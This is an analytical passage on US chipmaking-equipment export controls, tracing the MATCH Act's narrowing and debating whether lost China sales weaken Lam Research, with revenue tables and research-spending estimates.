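The original text would have closed much of the node-agnostic gap. It presumed that tools on the existing node-agnostic list needed country-wide controls, and it named tools for depositing and etching through-silicon vias. It also named cryogenic etch, which works at very low temperatures and helps make the deep holes in NAND memory. Agencies could exempt tools on the node-agnostic list if China already made comparable ones in high volume.

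The definition of a covered facility also included plants under common ownership with any Chinese toolmaker. SwaySure and PST share an owner with the toolmaker SiCarrier, so the definition would have covered them, though the Affiliates Rule probably would not.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill within weeks. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the new draft dropped the country-wide controls on cryogenic etch tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make. The draft kept a ban on foreign companies' sales to CXMT, YMTC and SMIC facilities that cannot receive American tools. National Technology's *US lawmakers narrow scope of China chip curbs bill* says it also kept the country-wide restriction on ASML's DUV immersion machines.

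The original bill also required a licence to service equipment at covered facilities, with a policy of refusing applications. The narrower draft kept the licence requirement but dropped the policy of refusal, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. Its effect on servicing would therefore depend heavily on how BIS handled applications.

These changes made the bill less able to address the problem in the Lam data. The narrower version would mainly subject ASML and Tokyo Electron to restrictions that Lam already faces, while many sales of node-agnostic tools to unlisted Chinese fabs could apparently continue.

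The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 36 to 8 on April 22 (BillTrack50, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

In early December, House and Senate leaders agreed to include three export-control bills in the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3. A Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), says lawmakers were working to include the MATCH Act and hoped for a final vote before the holiday recess. Leaders had not released the package as of December 4, so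 the servicing terms could still change. If the bill becomes law in December with its 150-day deadline intact, allies will have until May 2027.

### Could Chinese fabs manage without foreign servicing?

Supporters of the MATCH Act expect the servicing restrictions to have a large effect. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that tighter DUV export rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think advanced tools could stop working within a year.

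ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron employ many Chinese engineers locally, and Chinese fabs could hire them if their employers had to leave. Some specialists travel from the Netherlands and elsewhere, but local staff already do much of the routine work.

Parts may be harder to replace than people. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk says the bill is unclear about whether these companies could still deliver lasers if ASML could not service the machine. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might offer a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts.

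US toolmakers have needed a licence to service China's advanced fabs since October 2022, yet SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023. Losing American support evidently did not stop production, which gives some reason for caution about a wider servicing ban. But ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue servicing their tools, so this doesn't show what would happen if the US, the Netherlands and Japan all withdrew support. The risk for China seems greatest in lithography, where it has no good replacement for a broken machine. In etch and deposition, a ban could instead speed up the switch to Chinese tools.

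### Allied objections

According to 葉, the Dutch government calls the MATCH Act unacceptable "long-arm jurisdiction" because Washington would be regulating what a Dutch company sells from the Netherlands. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič says allies should agree on export controls through consultation. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed restrictions would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

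Allies have refused to comply before. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered US companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later.

ChinaTalk argues that the pipeline is an imperfect comparison for the MATCH Act. Western Europe saw the pipeline as important to its energy security, while the Act mainly threatens the income of a few companies. Washington has also been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years. Still, the threat works only if the United States is willing to punish companies its own chipmakers depend on. Fabs everywhere need ASML's EUV machines, so cutting the company off from American technology could do serious damage outside China.

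### The case for leaving older-chip sales open

A ban on all 300 mm tools would affect far more than AI chips. Cars, household devices, industrial equipment and weapons also use chips from older production lines. The committee acknowledges the risk to global supply and suggests that the United States could let companies keep servicing some existing older-chip fabs. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* reports that China's commerce ministry has warned that the proposed legislation would "severely disrupt" semiconductor supply chains. Beijing has an interest in saying so, but a sudden shortage of tools or spare parts could reduce the supply of ordinary chips.

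The committee thinks older-chip production is a security problem in itself, because military systems rely on older chips. It would change the threshold for putting a logic chipmaker on the Entity List from 16/14 nm to 45 nm. Someone who cares only about AI computing power need not accept this argument. For that person, the case against permitted tool sales depends on how many node-agnostic machines are used to make AI processors or their memory, which the committee's data do not show.

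Opponents of a broad ban also expect it to bring Chinese toolmakers more customers. The committee replies that Beijing already gives these companies about as much money as they can use, and that partial controls let them replace foreign machines one type at a time while chipmakers keep their fabs running with imports. The committee argues, as Khan did, that a broad ban would force the toolmakers to replace every type at once.

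That reply is more convincing for a complete fab than for etch and deposition alone, where Chinese machines are already relatively good. The committee would allow licences for tools that a Chinese company makes in substantial quantity and at comparable quality. Lam could therefore regain permission to sell some of its machines as Chinese etch tools improve, but its Chinese customers would then have less need to buy them.

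## The case that lost China sales weaken US toolmakers

Critics of the controls worry that the rules will weaken the US companies that have to follow them. China is the world's largest market for chip tools, and each new generation of machines is expensive to develop. A toolmaker that loses Chinese customers has less money for research, and any foreign rival that gets the orders has more. The United States could then lose the technical lead that lets it restrict these machines.

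*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024) sets out this case in detail. The CSIS report had funding from two US toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which could both gain sales from looser rules. Most of its evidence concerns US toolmakers as a group.

### How Chinese fabs replace American suppliers

The main danger that proponents of this argument describe is design-out, in which a customer replaces US suppliers with Chinese or third-country ones. An investor in the memory maker YMTC told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company used Chinese machines where it could, then looked for suppliers in any country other than the United States, and developed the machine with a supplier if neither option worked.

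Buyers go elsewhere as soon as a licence is refused, but Reinsch and colleagues think the damage to US toolmakers goes well beyond the banned sales. Chinese fabs avoid some American machines they could still legally buy, because a later rule might cut them off. Some US companies give up legal sales because the rules are complicated and mistakes are costly. Several US toolmakers told the researchers that they had quickly lost share in Chinese fabs to suppliers from third countries. Other industry sources said that foreign companies were advertising machines with no US parts and that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American components from its supply chain.

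The authors see design-out in etch, deposition, process control and testing tools. Their most specific example involves Lam. In August 2023, the *South China Morning Post* predicted that AMEC would soon hold 60% of the market for one kind of etcher, up from 24% in October 2022, and linked the rise to a steep fall in Lam's sales in mainland China.

Much of the rest comes from interviews with companies that have a stake in the policy. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that public data are too sparse to measure third-country design-out, and they suggest that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers on the share of Chinese tenders they win. The House Select Committee on the CCP later collected sales data that support them on one point. Tokyo Electron and ASML sold more to restricted Chinese companies as the US rules tightened.

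### The New York Fed study

CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, by Kirti Gupta, Chris Borges and Andrea Leonard Palazzi, describes how lost sales could lead to further losses. A company that sells less has to spread its fixed costs over fewer products and has less to invest, so its products become less competitive and its sales fall again. The authors call this a "death spiral" and present it as the worst case for the whole US chip industry, including chipmakers as well as toolmakers.

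The numbers behind this argument come mainly from an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The researchers examined what happened to US companies' share prices, accounts and business relationships after their Chinese customers came under export controls. For share prices, they measured the "abnormal" change, the part that general market movements don't explain.

Affected US companies' shares fell by an abnormal 2.5%, a total loss of $130 billion that lasted at least 20 days. Their revenue fell by 8.6%, and their profitability, bank credit and employment also declined. They ended relationships with the targeted Chinese companies without finding new buyers, even in allied countries, and became less willing to deal with Chinese companies that the controls did not target. The targeted companies found new Chinese suppliers, and non-US companies that sold to them earned higher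 revenue and profits.

This is better evidence than the interviews, but it is hard to apply to Lam. If $130 billion was about 2.5% of the affected companies' market value, together they were worth around $5 trillion, far more than all US toolmakers, so most of that value must have belonged to other kinds of companies. The two CSIS reports also describe the study differently. *Collateral Damage* dates the effects from the October 2022 rules, while Reinsch and colleagues write more generally of Chinese companies being added to US control lists. If the second description is right, the 8.6% is an average over many restrictions.

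The study also found that affected companies' capital spending had stayed stable. A death spiral would require companies to cut their investment, and they had not cut capital spending, which is one part of it, at the time of the study.

### What Lam expected to lose

In October 2022, Lam told investors that the new rules could reduce its 2023 revenue by up to $2.5 billion, about 46% of what it had been earning in China each year.

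Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place*, a research firm's analysis of the same rules, put Lam's annual loss lower, at $478 million to $1.73 billion. Rhodium assumed that a toolmaker would lose sales in proportion to the share of China's chipmaking capacity that the rules affected. It counted all fabs at 22 nm or below, since upgrading them would probably bring them under the controls. These had 32% of China's capacity, and Lam's annual China revenue was $5.412 billion, so the high estimate is

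$5.412 billion × 0.32 ≈ $1.73 billion

The low estimate leaves out foreign-owned fabs such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, which reduces the share to about 9%. That is probably too low, because Chinese fabs at these nodes were buying far more equipment than their capacity would suggest. Rhodium expected them to account for 30% of China's tool spending in 2023. Applying that percentage to Lam gives a loss of about $1.6 billion, even with foreign-owned fabs exempt.

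Rhodium Group also did not subtract any machines Lam might sell to other countries instead. It noted that most toolmakers had more than a year of unfilled orders at the time, so a machine denied to a Chinese fab might have gone to another customer.

### What Lam earned in China

The table below shows Lam's revenue from China, including sales to foreign-owned fabs there. The 2021 and 2025 figures are from the data service OpenCapital, and the 2022 figure is from Rhodium. The other three are estimates based mostly on OpenCapital's quarterly growth rates.

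| Fiscal year, ending in June | Lam's China revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.1 billion |
| 2022 | $5.4 billion |
| 2023 | about $4.5 billion |
| 2024 | about $6.3 billion |
| 2025 | $6.2 billion |
| 2026 | about $7.9 billion |

Lam's $2.5 billion forecast was for the calendar year. By the same method, its China revenue fell by roughly $0.7 billion, from about $5.5 billion in calendar 2022 to $4.8 billion in 2023. The forecast looked about right in the first half of 2023, when sales were more than $1 billion lower than a year earlier. Sales then doubled from one quarter to the next. The newspaper report about AMEC's gains appeared just as Lam's sales were recovering.

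The rules may have cost Lam more than $0.7 billion, because it might have sold much more without them. Reinsch and colleagues anticipated that US companies could sell more in China while losing share, because the market was growing so fast. Rising sales are therefore compatible with design-out, but so far they are harder to reconcile with the claim that Lam would have less money for research.

More recently, China's share of Lam's revenue has moved sharply from quarter to quarter. It was 43% in the quarter to September 2025, 26% in the quarter to June 2026 and 35% in the quarter to September 2026. Most of the drop to 26% came from revenue growth in other countries. Lam's total revenue rose from $5.32 billion in the September 2025 quarter (Lam Research, 2025) to $6.72 billion in the June 2026 quarter (Lam Research, 2026). Between those quarters, China revenue fell from $2.28 billion to about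 $1.75 billion, while revenue from all other countries rose from about $3.0 billion to $5.0 billion. If China revenue had not fallen, China's share would still have dropped to 31%.

Lam's revenue from China was $2.89 billion in the latest quarter, more than in any of the earlier quarters. Its total revenue was also a record, at $8.22 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026).

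In its quarterly filing that October, Lam nevertheless told investors that wider licence requirements had limited its access to China and reduced its revenue, EconoTimes reported. Lam also said that the effect could grow and that the rules exposed it more to foreign competition, but it did not name the competitors. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence about the size of the loss.

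Lam's estimates of particular losses are more informative, though another soon went out of date. On its October 2025 earnings call, Lam said it expected the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, to cost it about $200 million in the following quarter. Zacks' *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?* reported that in 2026 Lam expected to lose $600 million and China's share of revenue to fall below 30%. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, China's share was about 32%, and sales there were almost a fifth higher than a year earlier.

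### Stockpiling

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI center at CSIS, defends the controls in its paper *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. RAND, a research organisation that doesn't sell chipmaking equipment but whose researchers take part in this debate, funded the paper. Reinsch reviewed a draft.

Allen found that China revenue at Applied Materials, KLA and Lam combined grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate). Allen thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese fabs expected tighter rules and bought early. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM International predicted that Chinese purchases would fall while fabs absorbed what they had bought. The next month, a Lam executive spoke of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers.

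Lam's China revenue fell for three quarters from September 2024, but by only 8–10% compared with a year earlier. It then started growing again and was 47% higher in the quarter to September 2025. If Chinese fabs had only been buying early, a slump should have followed. Either they went back to stockpiling or they had a real use for most of the machines. The difference matters to Lam because some of the sales from stockpiling are ones it would otherwise make later.

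### Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking

Critics also say that the controls created Lam's Chinese competitors. Allen replies that China wanted such companies long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets by type of machine, including a 30% Chinese share of equipment for 20–14 nm production before 2025. AMEC received state investment in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's rules.

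Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending has grown very fast since 2015, both before and after the controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. The slowdown could mean that the later rules worked by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts, or that stockpiled foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. Allen says there isn't enough data to tell which. The data also exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts and may be spending heavily.

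The research figures rule out the simplest version of the critics' argument, that the 2022 controls started the boom, but they don't show what would have happened without any controls. Spending might have slowed much more once the first government money ran out, and some of the growth before 2022 could have been a reaction to earlier US measures. Allen concedes that when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips in 2018, the move made a huge impression on China's leaders, who then gave the chip industry more support.

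YMTC is the clearest case. In 2019 it began a campaign to replace its American suppliers because it feared future US controls, although no significant ones applied to it yet. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time. This supports the critics' claim that restricting one Chinese company drives others away, but it also suggests that leaving a company off the list does little to keep it as a customer.

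The two sides disagree about how much market share Chinese toolmakers have gained. Reinsch and colleagues report that the share of tools made in China rose from 21% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, and that local companies won 47% of equipment tenders from Chinese foundries in the first eight months of 2023. Allen puts their 2023 share at 9.6% of what customers in China spent, and cites an estimate of 15% by the research firm Bernstein. Counting contracts instead of dollars could explain part of this gap, if Chinese toolmakers mostly win orders for cheaper machines. The dollar figures are the better guide to the effect on Lam's revenue.

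Selling to China also helps it develop. Toolmakers train their customers to get the most from each machine, and Allen's industry sources said that before October 2022 this sometimes included contract research on advanced production. Allen gives solar power as an example. The United States never restricted the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment.

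Reinsch and colleagues agree that relaxing the controls would not fully reverse design-out, because Chinese buyers have lost trust in US suppliers. Allen says no US policy could persuade China to give up on replacing US suppliers. If either is right, much of the harm has already happened and Washington can't fully undo it by relaxing the controls. Any new restriction is then best judged by how much harm it would add.

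### Production moves abroad

Allen calls the move of production out of the United States one of the most striking effects of the controls. In 2016, the three big US toolmakers' China sales were 1.1 times the value of the chip tools shipped from the United States to China. The ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, so by then most of the machines came from other countries.

The early rules gave companies a reason to move production abroad, because some covered only goods shipped from US soil. In 2020, KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect tools from its California plant, but apparently not those from Israel and Singapore. Lam has built its largest manufacturing site in Malaysia. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* reports that Applied Materials does half its manufacturing in Singapore, and warns that losing domestic production would reduce Washington's leverage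 over China. Companies also move production for other reasons, including tariffs, so the controls may not account for the whole change.

Shipping from Malaysia no longer helps Lam avoid a licence, but Chinese customers may still prefer it. Allen's sources said some customers were requiring toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and remove all US citizens from the supply chain.

These moves also make US export figures a poor measure of toolmakers' losses. *Collateral Damage* cites a fall in US chip-tool exports to China from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023. Toolmakers may have kept some of those lost exports as sales from factories outside the US, which would reduce American manufacturing jobs but leave the companies' research budgets intact.

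### How much research spending is at risk

Finally, Allen argues that the controls mostly move demand to other countries. If a Chinese fab can't make advanced chips, fabs in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will make them and buy the tools to do it. ASML's chief financial officer told analysts in 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers, with no separate assumption about China.

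The argument that demand lost in China will move to other countries works better for ASML than for Lam. Nobody else sells EUV machines, so ASML gets the order wherever the chips are made. But if a Chinese fab buys its etcher from AMEC or Tokyo Electron and makes the chips anyway, Lam loses the sale and gets no extra order from a fab elsewhere. The more easily China can replace a machine, the less of the demand for it will move to other countries.

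Lam's accounts for the year to June 2026 show how much depends on this. It had revenue of $23.2 billion and spent $2.38 billion on research and development, or about 10% of revenue. China provided roughly 34% of revenue. Suppose that all of Lam's China sales disappear and that it cuts research in proportion to its lost revenue. If m is the fraction of the lost sales that it makes up in other countries, then

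research at risk = $2.38 billion × 0.34 × (1 − m)

If Lam replaced none of its lost China sales, its research spending would fall by about $810 million a year, to $1.57 billion. If it replaced 80% of them, spending would fall by about $160 million, to $2.2 billion, which is more than the $2.1 billion it spent in the previous fiscal year.

Lam would not have to cut research in proportion to its lost sales, however. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was about 50%. If Lam lost $7.9 billion of sales, replaced none of them and kept its whole research budget, its operating profit would fall by about $4.0 billion, from $8.2 billion to about $4.2 billion. This assumes that China sales are as profitable as the rest and that overheads stay the same. Shareholders would suffer badly, but the death spiral would start only if managers cut research to protect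 profits, or if a downturn elsewhere came at the same time.

A more serious risk to Lam's technical lead is that Chinese rivals would use the money to develop competing machines. If they won all $7.9 billion of those sales and spent 10% of the revenue on research, their research spending would rise by nearly $800 million a year. They would also learn from running their machines in working fabs, and Lam could not offset that just by maintaining its own research budget.
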